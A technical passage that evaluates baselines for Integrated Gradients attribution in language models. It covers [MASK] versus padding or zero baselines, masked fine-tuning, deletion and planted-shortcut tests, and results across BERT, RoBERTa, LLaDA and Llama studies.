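Masked training pushes a model to treat [MASK] as an unknown word, because predicting well around a gap requires allowing for every word that could fill it. With perfect training, the model's output is the weighted average over possible fillers given in the previous section. Madsen and colleagues therefore call [MASK] a learned representation of "no information at this position".

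Training does not push the usual alternatives to represent missing information in this way. A vector of zeros is just another point in the embedding space and may lie near a real word. Padding tokens fill short texts up to a common length, and software normally hides them from the other positions, so a model has little chance to learn what padding in the middle of a sentence would mean. Enguehard objects that the padding embedding is untrained, while Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect that training may have changed it, but neither possibility makes it a good stand-in for an unknown word.

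The average of all word embeddings is another possible baseline, but it may not represent an unknown word, because the model's output for the average embedding can differ from its average output across words. Suppose a vocabulary has two words with the one-number embeddings −1 and 1, and the model computes $x^2$. Both words give an output of 1, so an unknown word should also give 1, but the average embedding is 0, which gives an output of 0.

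This is a good reason to prefer [MASK] in a model that has learned to make predictions despite the relevant kind of gap, but it is not evidence about gaps that training did not cover.

### Why an output near zero is weak evidence

Sinha Roy and Kundu also offer a measurement. They follow the advice that a baseline should give an output near zero, and compare texts made only of [MASK] with texts made only of padding:

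| Text made only of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

From 25 tokens upwards, the [MASK] baseline's score is clearly closer to zero. But some of these scores exceed 1, so they are not probabilities, and a raw score of zero need not mean that the model has no information. Without information about a review, a sentiment classifier should base its output on how common each class is. If the output were the log-odds that a review is positive, the right value for an empty review would be 0 in a balanced dataset but 0.80 in a dataset with 69% positive reviews, which would match the padding baseline's score.

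An informative text can also produce an output of zero. For example, a review that praises the acting and condemns the plot may leave a classifier exactly undecided. And the output for a fully masked text doesn't show how the model treats a single [MASK] among real words, which is what mask occlusion depends on.

The ranking also changes from model to model. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared zero, [MASK], padding and average baselines on BERTAgent, which scores how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals and is based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The zero vector gave the output closest to zero at most lengths, except between about 10 and 20 tokens, where padding and the average were closer. The output for [MASK] was farther from zero than the output for the zero vector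 at every length. [MASK] also came last, by a small but consistent margin, when Aghababaei and colleagues deleted the highest-scored words, and they chose the zero baseline.

[MASK] had the smallest completeness gap in their study, which is a practical advantage because fewer steps give an accurate integral. But this isn't evidence that [MASK] represents missing information, since a path can be easy to integrate whatever its starting point represents.

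### Whole masks and blends

The claim that [MASK] is in-distribution can refer to texts in which [MASK] replaces whole tokens or to embeddings that blend [MASK] with a word.

For whole tokens, the claim holds if training masked that part of the text at a similar rate. The randomised rate is what *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) names as the main difference between masked diffusion and BERT, and it makes a large difference here. With a rate $t$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that exactly $k$ of $N$ tokens turn into [MASK] is

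$$\int_0^1 \binom{N}{k}\, t^k (1-t)^{N-k}\, dt = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

for every $k$. In a text of 25 tokens, a single [MASK] and a completely masked text each come up once in 26 examples. The baselines of both the one-token path and the joint path are therefore familiar states. In BERT's pretraining, where each token has a 12% chance of becoming [MASK], about 14% of 25-token texts would contain exactly one. All 25 would be masked with a probability of about $10^{-23}$. The one-token baseline is familiar to a pretrained BERT and the joint-path baseline is not.

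Blends are another matter, because no masking rate, however high, produces an embedding that is 40% "France" and 60% [MASK].

Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the integration as running along "a path of states the model was trained on", because the model has replaced tokens with [MASK] countless times during training. That reason supports their description only at the two ends of the path. With 50 steps, 49 of the 50 gradients in Equation 16 come from blends of the two ends.

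Apart from numerical error, this affects only joint-path scores, for both logits and smooth concept activations. If Madsen and colleagues use the joint path, their division of credit between prompt tokens depends on states that masking never produced.

Some recent diffusion models use blends, which gives indirect evidence about how models handle them. *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) replaces the plain [MASK] embedding at positions the model has not yet filled with a mixture of [MASK] and the model's own top predictions, so that partial information carries over between steps. It fine-tunes the 7-billion-parameter Dream model to work with such mixtures and reports more accurate and faster generation. A model can evidently learn to use blends, but the method includes its own training procedure, so a model without such training may not be able to.

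*Lost in Interpolation* (2026) examines why this kind of feedback fails and treats the geometry of the mixture as a separate choice. Straight-line mixing tends to shorten vectors. The midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length has 71% of that length, so the vector for a half-masked word can differ from both endpoints in length as well as direction. Neither paper tests Integrated Gradients, and their mixtures contain predicted words at response positions, whereas attribution blends real words in the prompt. Training on blended prompts would be the direct way to expose the model to the joint path's intermediate states.

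Sinha Roy and Kundu try to avoid blends by bending the path towards real words. Their method works as follows:

1. Place evenly spaced points on the straight line from [MASK] to the word.
2. Find the vocabulary words nearest to each point and select one as an anchor.
3. Adjust the entries of the anchor's embedding that lie outside the range between the baseline and the word, so that every entry moves in one direction along the path.

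After the third step, the points generally no longer match any word, so the method only reduces the problem. It is also less numerically accurate: the median completeness gap was between 15% and 31% of the total across their tests, far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for the straight line. Enguehard points out that even if a path were made entirely of real words, moving every position at once could produce an intermediate sentence with a quite different meaning.

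### Fine-tuning can erase the meaning of [MASK]

The BERT classifiers in attribution studies have usually been fine-tuned without [MASK]. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a BERT model that is fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of single words and whose predictions are explained by replacing the word with [MASK]. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for [MASK] alone. Nothing in the fine-tuning data indicates what this output should be, so the random seed and training settings largely determine it. Suppose two equally accurate training runs both give "good" a 0.9 probability of being positive, but give [MASK] 0.2 and 0.8. Then "good" scores 0.7 in one model and 0.1 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

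Hase and colleagues accept that, for a given model, replacing the word caused the drop from 0.9 to 0.2. They object that the resulting importance score partly reflects chance, while people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every training example in which only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens remain, with the same label as the original. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. They also compared five ways to remove a token: deleting it, using a zero vector, using a special token such as [MASK], averaging the predictions over possible replacements, and blocking the other positions from reading it. Some of these produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but the extra training helped much more than the choice of method. Because every altered copy lacks at least half of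 its tokens, the training does not directly cover a text missing only one token.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, cover that range with masked fine-tuning. Half of each batch stays intact, and each example in the other half gets its own masking rate between 0% and 100%. They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, with five random seeds each. Madsen also co-wrote the Guide Labs paper, which extends the idea from fine-tuning to pretraining.

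One of their tests measures accuracy on completely masked texts, which contain no information except their length. A sensible classifier should do at least as well on these as someone who always guesses the most common class. After ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa did worse than that, giving definite but wrong answers for texts with no words in them. After masked fine-tuning it reached the expected level, and its accuracy on intact texts did not fall. Training only on masked texts did reduce that accuracy, so half of each batch is left intact. Masked fine-tuning needs up to about twice as many passes through the data, and on two synthetic datasets some runs of the larger model failed to converge.

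Partly masked texts have no such simple standard, so Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used a statistical test. They recorded the distribution of the model's internal values on masked validation texts and checked whether the values on masked test texts fitted it. In the test texts, they masked the highest-scored tokens, because that differs from masking at random. Only models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Models with ordinary fine-tuning came closer to passing on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and the researchers suspect that BoolQ's small training set left the model too little time to forget [MASK].

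This test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that inputs are familiar. At least one result was also doubtful, because the test flagged completely masked texts in a synthetic dataset even though the model performed as it should on them. The paper attributes this to the small number of such texts in the validation data. Together with the majority-class result, the test is still the most direct support for the idea that suitable training makes [MASK] a usable baseline. However, it only covers classifiers whose input tokens are fully replaced by [MASK], not the blends of [MASK] and token embeddings that integrated gradients uses.

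### Prompts, responses and training stages

Large diffusion models are trained in several stages, and the masking changes between them. For most of Steerling-8B's pretraining, the masking rate followed a bell curve whose centre rose from 0.2 to 0.8. Near the end of this schedule, a typical block of 64 tokens had about 51 masks, so texts with only one missing word were rare. Madsen and colleagues blame the schedule for a loss of knowledge and reasoning ability, and they returned to uniform rates for the next 150 billion tokens. The change also suits attribution because it restores lightly masked texts to the training data.

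Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests, matters most for attributing an answer to a prompt. LLaDA's pretraining masks tokens throughout the text, but its instruction tuning masks only the response, so prompts in this stage never contain [MASK]. Ordinary fine-tuning of BERT doesn't use [MASK] at all. Because LLaDA still trains on [MASK] in responses, it is less likely to lose what it learned about the token altogether, but it may lose the ability to follow an instruction with a missing word.

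Madsen and colleagues mask both prompt and response tokens to keep masked prompts in-distribution. The loss covers only the final response, so masking the prompt teaches the model how to answer when part of the request is missing, which is very close to the question that input attribution is used to answer.

Steerling-8B's instruction tuning draws one masking rate for each training example and applies it to both the prompt and the response, so when 90% of the response is masked, about 90% of the prompt is too. Training therefore often includes gaps in the prompt but rarely combines a nearly intact prompt with a nearly empty response. Mask occlusion at the start of generation needs that combination, because it leaves a single gap in the prompt while the response is still fully masked. LLaDA's instruction tuning routinely pairs an intact prompt with a masked response but never masks part of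 the prompt. Steerling-8B's earlier training helps somewhat because it draws a separate rate for each block of 64 tokens, so a lightly masked block can precede a heavily masked one. Drawing separate rates for the prompt and response during instruction tuning would cover the combination directly.

### [MASK] is also a signal to the model

Even a model that handles [MASK] competently may respond to its presence in ways that have little to do with the word it replaced.

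*Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* (Meng, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) compares RoBERTa's hidden states on 5 million tokens of text with 15% of the tokens masked and with the text intact. At each layer, they counted the independent directions needed to capture 90% of the variation in the hidden states. The masked texts needed more directions than the intact ones at almost every layer, and the difference grew in the deeper layers. Meng and colleagues conclude that the model reserves part of its capacity for [MASK] and leaves that part unused when a text contains only real words.

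[MASK] represents missing information only at the input, because the model has to predict the word at each masked position. All masked positions start with the same embedding and differ only in their position vectors. Their states must become more varied from layer to layer as they take in context, so that the model can make a separate prediction for each one. By the upper layers, a masked position holds the model's guess about the word.

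This complicates Enguehard's view of [MASK] as a point ideally equally close to every word. Replacing "France" with [MASK] removes a word and also activates the model's mechanism for guessing one. For mask occlusion, the guessing is harmless as long as it affects the output only as an average over fillers would. On the joint path, the blends may partly activate this mechanism, and masked training doesn't determine what the model should do then.

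In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) found that extra [MASK] tokens damage the performance of diffusion models, though ideally they should have no effect because they carry no information about the task. The models were given puzzles such as picking the adjective from three words, where they had to infer the rule from examples in the prompt. Each prompt mixed 10 relevant examples with 40 irrelevant ones. The answer took up one masked position, and the researchers appended varying numbers of extra [MASK] tokens after it.

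| Model | Largest drop in accuracy with extra masks | Largest drop with extra dots |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, base | 23 points | 3 points |
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 27 points | 10 points |

The comparison with dots rules out repetition as the main cause. The harm also grew with the number of irrelevant examples, which suggests the masks interfere with the use of context. Dream was more robust, losing 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks, and dots affected it about as much as masks did. Piskorz and colleagues suspect this is because Dream started out as a next-token model, so [MASK] is less central to it.

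Random masking rarely produces a long intact text followed by a long run of masks, which could explain the base model's result. But instruction tuning gives LLaDA exactly this pattern, and the tuned model did no better, so training on it was not enough to make the masks neutral.

Their gradients show that the size of a gradient at [MASK] is a poor guide to how much the [MASK] matters. With 50 extra masks, the answer's logit in the base LLaDA model was over forty times as sensitive to an average extra mask as to an average real token. The ratio for the base Dream model was even higher, although the masks hardly hurt its accuracy.

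These masks came after the answer, not in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test the [MASK] baseline itself. But it suggests that a model like LLaDA may use the prompt less if many response positions are still masked when the logit is read, which may shrink the scores of all prompt tokens. Subtracting two outputs with the same masked positions doesn't correct for this, because the masks change how strongly the prompt affects both. The joint path also starts from a prompt made entirely of masks, where any effect of the number of masks would be greatest.

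Piskorz and colleagues made LLaDA's accuracy depend much less on the number of appended masks by fine-tuning it for about 1,200 steps on pairs of inputs that differed only in that number, with a penalty whenever the two predictions differed. Filling in the extra positions over 40 steps, which is closer to how people normally run these models, also restored the accuracy lost by appending masks.

### What a masked token leaves behind

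Even an ideal [MASK] leaves a token's position and the length of the text intact. If long reviews in a dataset tend to be hostile, a classifier can lean towards "hostile" on a fully masked long review, and integrated gradients will not attribute that part of the output to any word. If the tokenizer splits a word in two, masking the word leaves two masks, which reveals that it does not have a single token of its own.

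Context often gives away the word itself. Take the prompt "The Louvre is in France, whose capital is". With "France" masked, a model might still guess it with a probability of 0.95. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 after "France" and 0.1 after any other country, its probability with the mask is

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$$

Masking "France" lowers the probability by only 0.04. The drop would be much larger in "We flew to France, whose capital is", because the context gives few clues about the masked word. The score measures what a word adds beyond what the model can infer from the rest of the text, so predictable words score low even when the model makes full use of them.

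A masked position also tells the model that some word belongs there, which is different from there being no word. Consider a review that calls a film "very good". Deleting "very" leaves "good", and the probability that the review is positive might slip from 0.95 to 0.90. Masking it leaves a gap that "not" could fill as well. If the model expects words like "very" with a probability of 0.7 and "not" with 0.3, and "not good" is positive with a probability of 0.1, the masked review comes out at

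$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.1 \approx 0.70$$

"Very" scores 0.05 when it is deleted and 0.25 when it is replaced with [MASK]. Most of the [MASK] score comes from "very" ruling out "not" in that position. Both scores are correct, but the [MASK] score does not measure the effect of leaving the word out.

### Models without a trained [MASK]

Most users of next-token models have no [MASK] token to use as a baseline. For models like GPT, Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest the zero vector or the padding token. Both are convenient but have the weakness that Hase and colleagues describe, because training does little or nothing to determine the model's output for these inputs.

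Madsen, Reddy and Chandar outline several ways to make a next-token model treat a mask as missing information. One is to train the model on randomly masked inputs while it still predicts the real next token, which would teach it to handle gaps. Another is to convert it into a masked language model, as others have done, though this is mainly an option for classification. For a model that follows instructions, it may be enough to explain in the prompt that "[REDACTED]" marks removed text. This needs no training, but the explanation becomes part of the input, and the marker consists of ordinary tokens with their own associations, such as court files and secrecy.

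Replacing a word with real alternatives avoids artificial tokens. A user can swap "France" for "Germany" and measure the change in output, or average the output over several plausible words, which approximates the effect of an ideal [MASK]. Averaging takes one forward pass per alternative and requires a source of plausible words, such as a separate masked model.

The same average can check models that do have a [MASK] token. One can sample, say, 20 fillers for a gap from the model's predictions, average the probability of "Paris" over them, and compare that average with the probability of "Paris" when the gap holds [MASK]. A large, consistent difference would mean that the model does not treat [MASK] as an unknown word in that text.

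## Tests that delete the highest-scored tokens

Most published comparisons of attribution methods for text use a deletion test. The experimenter removes the highest-scored words from a text and measures how much the model's prediction changes. If the scores identify the words that the model relied on, the prediction should change a lot. These tests don't require correct scores to compare against, so they work on any model and any text. But their results depend on what replaces the removed words, which papers often describe vaguely.

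### Three measures

Later studies of Integrated Gradients on text mostly copied the test format of *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021), which takes the highest-scored 20% of the words and applies three measures. Suppose a classifier gives a ten-word review a 0.95 probability of being hostile. The highest-scored 20% is then two words.

| Measure | Change to the text | New probability | Result | Better |
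|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | padding replaces the top two words | 0.40 | ln(0.40/0.95) = −0.86 | lower |
| Comprehensiveness | the top two words are gone | 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 | higher |
| Sufficiency | only the top two words remain | 0.85 | 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 | lower |

Despite its name, the log-odds measure is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities. The logarithm gives great weight to texts on which the predicted probability falls close to zero. A fall from 0.95 to 0.01 counts as −4.55, over five times as much as a fall from 0.95 to 0.40, although the drop in probability is less than twice as large.

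Comprehensiveness rewards a method for finding all of the evidence, including repeated evidence, while sufficiency rewards it for finding a small set of words that is enough by itself, which can be easy in long texts. For RoBERTa on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, Enguehard reports a sufficiency of almost zero for his one-token method, so the model was on average about as confident on a fifth of each review as on the whole.

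The joint path can do better than the one-token path when words are redundant. Adding a third word to the earlier example of "French" and "France" gives the target $10\min(1, a+b) + 2c$. The joint path scores the words 5, 5 and 2, and masking its top two lowers the target by 10. The one-token path scores them 0, 0 and 2, and masking its top two lowers the target by only 2. But if the test masks a single word, no method can beat mask occlusion, because its top word is by definition the one whose masking lowers the target most.

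All three measures depend only on which words score in the top 20%, which is five words in a 25-word sentence. A method can therefore do well even if the sizes of its scores are badly wrong.

### A path through real words

Sanyal and Ren wanted to avoid computing gradients at blends that match no word. Their method, Discretized Integrated Gradients, replaces the straight line with a route past real words:

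1. Start at the word's embedding and pick an anchor from its 500 nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Adjust any entry of the anchor's embedding that lies outside the range between the word and the baseline, and use the result as a point on the path.
3. Repeat the search from the anchor until there are 30 points.

The two rules tried for picking the anchor were to take the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment and to take the neighbour with the most entries already in range.

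The tests used BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, each fine-tuned on three sets of film reviews: SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. With padding as the baseline, Sanyal and Ren report that their path beat the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on SST2, comprehensiveness rose from 0.237 with the straight-line path to 0.292 with theirs. In a separate study, people ranked highlighted sentences by how well the highlights justified the prediction, and also preferred the new method. These rankings measure how convincing the highlights look, which can differ from how well they reflect what the model computed.

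The evidence that staying near real words caused the gain is weaker. Sanyal and Ren tried anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. For DistilBERT on IMDB, the random version scored −0.834 on log-odds, against −0.446 for the straight line and −0.878 for the best version. Random anchors therefore achieved about nine tenths of the gain without any search for a suitable neighbour. Sanyal and Ren interpret this as support for staying close to some real word, related or not. But the correlation between distance from real words and log-odds ranged from 1.00 for DistilBERT on SST2 to −0.68 for RoBERTa on IMDB, with each correlation calculated from only three methods.

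The route also makes the integral harder to compute, because adding points lengthens the path instead of refining the sum. Going from 10 to 300 points raised the completeness gap from 2.3% to 11% on this route, but lowered it from 8.1% to 0.7% on the straight line.

### The [MASK] baseline removes the advantage

Enguehard repeated the nine combinations in 2023, once with [MASK] as the baseline and once with padding. Averaging his comprehensiveness figures over the nine gives:

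| Path | Padding baseline | [MASK] baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, straight line | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Joint, through real words | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| One-token, straight line | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The path through real words beat the straight line in all nine combinations when the baseline was padding, but lost in all nine when it was [MASK]. The path through real words used 30 steps and the straight line used 50, but step counts make little difference in these tests, as shown below. Enguehard concludes that the discreteness of word embeddings may matter less than Sanyal and Ren supposed. Going through real words may have been compensating for a poor baseline.

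On average, the choice of baseline made little difference to the one-token path. This is probably because the rest of the sentence stays in place, so an odd replacement disturbs the model less than a text made entirely of padding. RoBERTa on IMDB was an exception, going from 0.291 with padding to 0.404 with [MASK].

For BERT on SST2, Enguehard also varied the number of steps. All rows below use the [MASK] baseline.

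| Method | Steps | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint path | 50 | −0.981 | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.304 |
| Joint path | 250 | −0.999 | 0.352 | 0.355 | 0.055 |
| One-token path | 10 | −1.14 | 0.373 | 0.322 | 4.93 |
| One-token path | 50 | −1.19 | 0.392 | 0.312 | 4.82 |

The one-token path did better on all three measures here, and in 23 of the 27 comparisons across models and datasets, even though its completeness gap was about sixteen times as large at 50 steps. How closely the scores add up to the total change evidently has little to do with how well they identify the most important words.

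Enguehard attributes the result to the intermediate sentences, which stay closer in meaning to the original when only one word changes. But a word's one-token score equals its mask occlusion score, so the intermediate sentences don't affect its total. The one-token path's success is therefore at least as much evidence for occlusion. Using more steps improved the path's results slightly, presumably by bringing the sum closer to the occlusion score.

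On the joint path, more steps made almost no difference, and other studies had similar results. Sanyal and Ren found that log-odds on the straight line stayed between −0.93 and −0.98 while the completeness gap fell more than tenfold. Aghababaei and colleagues found that the curves for 50 and 1,000 steps nearly coincided. Deletion tests are too coarse to reveal integration error, so a good result doesn't mean the integral is accurate.

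### When the test matches the score

A score computed against [MASK] estimates the effect of replacing a word with [MASK]. A test that removes words by masking them measures the same effect, so it favours these scores over ones computed against padding or zeros. In the earlier "very good" example, masking "very" lowered the probability by 0.25 and deleting it lowered the probability by 0.05, so only a masking test would reward a high rank for "very".

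Enguehard describes all three of his measures as masking words, and refers to Sanyal and Ren for the details. Gradient times input has no baseline, so its ranking of words can't change when the baseline does. On Rotten Tomatoes, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the same in the [MASK] and padding tables for all three models, apart from rounding, but its log-odds differ, going from −0.438 to −0.806 for BERT. This is probably because the log-odds test switched its replacement token along with the baseline, while the other two measures deleted words in both cases. The padding figures for DistilBERT also match those of Sanyal and Ren exactly, which supports this explanation.

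| Study | Baseline of the scores | Replacement in log-odds | Replacement in the other two measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and Ren | padding | padding | none (deletion) |
| Enguehard, main results | [MASK] | apparently [MASK] | apparently none |
| Enguehard, appendix | padding | apparently padding | apparently none |
| Sinha Roy and Kundu | [MASK] for their own method | apparently padding | apparently none |
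| Aghababaei and colleagues | zero, [MASK], padding or average | not used | none (deletion) |

So log-odds can't be compared between Enguehard's two sets of tables. Comprehensiveness, which is tested without inserting either token, can be compared, and it gives the cleanest evidence in these studies for [MASK] as a baseline. On Rotten Tomatoes, the joint path's score improved from 0.208 to 0.341 for DistilBERT, from 0.151 to 0.354 for RoBERTa and from 0.201 to 0.307 for BERT.

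The match between score and test may also have exaggerated the one-token path's advantage. With the [MASK] baseline, its average log-odds were 16% better than the joint path's, but its average comprehensiveness was only 7% better. This is only weak evidence, because the two measures have different scales.

Under the definition of faithfulness that Madsen and colleagues use, the test must remove tokens the same way the score does, so masking is the right test of a [MASK] score in a model trained with masks. But this test can't show that [MASK] is a better baseline than padding. Mask occlusion can fail only if the test masks several tokens at once or removes them in some other way.

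### Better path or better baseline?

Sinha Roy and Kundu's uniform variant of 2024 changed both the path and the baseline. They compared it with the straight-line path and with Sanyal and Ren's discretized path, using BERT and DistilBERT. For DistilBERT on SST2, comprehensiveness was 0.389 for the uniform variant, 0.301 for Sanyal and Ren's path and 0.248 for the straight line.

Their straight-line figures on SST2 are identical to those that Sanyal and Ren published for a padding baseline. The comparison therefore seems to set a new path from [MASK] against an old path from padding, and the baseline alone could account for the gain. Enguehard's results for a straight line from [MASK] suggest that it does. Comprehensiveness:

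| Model and dataset | Uniform discretized path, [MASK] | Straight line, [MASK] |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST2 | 0.389 | 0.445 |
| BERT, SST2 | 0.293 | 0.345 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.365 | 0.534 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.191 | 0.302 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.273 | 0.341 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.280 | 0.307 |

The figures come from separate papers, and the IMDB samples differ, so the exact margins mean little. But the straight-line path does better in every row, and with the same number of steps it takes about a sixth of the time.

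Sinha Roy and Kundu also tested a BERT model that answers questions by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage. They masked the highest-scored half of the tokens in each of 950 examples. For the start of the answer, comprehensiveness was 0.742 for their method and 0.732 for the straight line. Most reasonable rankings probably do about equally well when half of the tokens are masked.

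### A case where [MASK] came last

Aghababaei and colleagues tested four baselines on BERTAgent and found that [MASK] did worst, by a small but statistically significant margin. The other three, zero, padding and the average, did about equally well. The tests used about 4,700 texts: tweets about COVID-19, sentences from film reviews, sentences from stories about verbal aggression, and very short posts. They deleted varying fractions of the words and inserted nothing in their place, so the test matched none of the baselines.

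This conflicts with Enguehard's finding for RoBERTa, where the [MASK] baseline's comprehensiveness was more than double the padding baseline's on two of the three datasets. Differences between the set-ups may explain the conflict. BERTAgent outputs a score on a continuous scale, and Aghababaei and colleagues ranked words by the absolute value of their attributions, so a word that opposed the overall score could also be among the first deleted. Fine-tuning may also have changed how BERTAgent represents [MASK]. A baseline that works well for one fine-tuned classifier may not work for another with the same architecture.

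They also compared the two paths, using a zero baseline for both. The one-token path took 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for the joint path. The one-token path improved only comprehensiveness, and only on texts of up to about ten tokens. With this baseline, a one-token score equals the effect of replacing a word with a zero vector, so the result provides little evidence about mask occlusion.

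### Generative models

Researchers have recently run similar tests on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. These models have no trained [MASK], so each study has to choose another baseline. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the embedding of the end-of-sequence token, which it calls neutral. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) uses zeros. The results apply to Integrated Gradients in general, and only indirectly to the [MASK] version.

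Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks: completing a fact, finding a related word despite a distracting sentence, and continuing a Wikipedia biography. They used a "soft" version of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly sets token embeddings to zero with probabilities that depend on the tokens' scores. The table gives averages over the six models on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no better than random scores.

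| Method | Facts | Related words | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, joint path | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Integrated Gradients, one-token path | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

Noiser, the paper's own method, adds a little random noise to one token at a time and records the drop in the output's probability. Occlusion clearly beat the joint path on two tasks and roughly tied with it on the facts task.

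Some of these numbers may be unreliable. One-token scores and occlusion should agree if they use the same replacement and target, but here they are far apart. The implementations must differ, perhaps in the replacement, the number of steps or the way they combine embedding dimensions. On the related-words task, eight of the ten methods have the same figures for both Gemma models to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

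*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identified a more general flaw in the soft measures. They use scores as probabilities of keeping a word, so a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores did better on soft sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089. Some of Noiser's large lead could come from the same effect.

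Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words. After this rescaling, Integrated Gradients beat random scores on sufficiency for both an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. On comprehensiveness, it beat random scores on one of these models and tied with them on the other. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, its comprehensiveness was slightly worse than that of random scores, at 0.366 against 0.377.

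The evaluation also included a conventional test on two sentiment datasets and a set of yes/no questions. Deletion removes the highest-ranked tokens, 5% at a time, and records how often the predicted label flips, so more flips are better. Insertion adds tokens in the same order, and fewer flips are better. Times are in seconds per IMDB review.

| Method | Deletion, Llama | Deletion, Mistral | Insertion, Llama | Insertion, Mistral | Time, Llama |
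|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 0.245 | 0.252 | 0.153 | 0.152 | 6.45 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.150 | 0.162 | 45.20 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.95 |
| Gradient times input | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.63 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 0.224 | – |

Integrated Gradients did only slightly better than random scores on deletion, but clearly better on insertion. Value Zeroing, the closest of the tested methods to occlusion, zeroes a token's representation inside the model and measures the effect. It did much better on deletion but took seven times as long, because it needs many forward passes on long reviews. Huang and Chan point out that it should in theory be unbeatable in a test that tracks the predicted probability, since it measures the causal effect directly. This is the same circularity as with [MASK], and counting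 label flips instead of tracking the probability reduces it.

Sixteen steps is few for a network of this size, and more might help. But gradient times input, which is equivalent to Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and one step at the real input, did slightly better in a tenth of the time. DeepLIFT also did better than Integrated Gradients on both models. It is the method most similar to layer-wise relevance propagation in these comparisons, none of which included relevance propagation itself. On BERT classifiers the order was reversed: Enguehard measured a comprehensiveness of 0.090 for DeepLIFT on SST2 and 0.345 for the joint path from [MASK]. Results from small masked classifiers evidently don't carry over to large generative models with a different baseline.

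*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes finding scores by optimisation. The method adds an adjustable bias to the attention each token receives. An optimiser raises the biases that make the target output more probable, while a penalty keeps most of them small, and the final biases are the scores. The paper tests these scores by removing the lowest-scored tokens from long documents and checking whether the model can still answer questions, which is a form of sufficiency test.

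| Method | Accuracy with 50% removed | Accuracy with 95% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-bias optimisation | 81.7% | 51.2% |
| AT2, a learned weighting of attention | 81.2% | 36.2% |
| Gradient times input | 79.3% | 9.8% |
| Equal scores for all tokens | 45.5% | 0.0% |

These figures are for Qwen3-14B. The methods are hard to tell apart at 50% and separate only in the harsher test. Zhang and colleagues tested gradient times input, the simplest method related to Integrated Gradients, but not Integrated Gradients itself, so the weak result on long documents applies only to gradient times input. The optimiser takes 50 to 200 steps per target, each with a forward and a backward pass, so it needs about as much compute as a joint path with the same number of steps.

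## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

The result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted tokens. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training data that determines the label, training a model on that data, confirming that the model uses the cue, and checking whether the attribution method ranks the cue first. The last step needs no altered text, so it doesn't favour a baseline that happens to match the replacement. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modify datasets in this way in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* because natural data has no correct attributions to compare against.

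Failing a planted-cue test is more informative than passing one, because a planted cue is usually simpler than the evidence in natural text. A method may find a nonsense token that determines the label by itself and still fail on a review whose tone depends on thirty ordinary words. The planted answer also specifies only which tokens should rank highest, not how large their scores should be.

### Shortcuts planted in BERT classifiers

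Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in the SST2 and IMDB film reviews and in a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds:

- **Single token:** the token "#0" or "#1" gives the label.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" gives the label only if another special token is also in the text.
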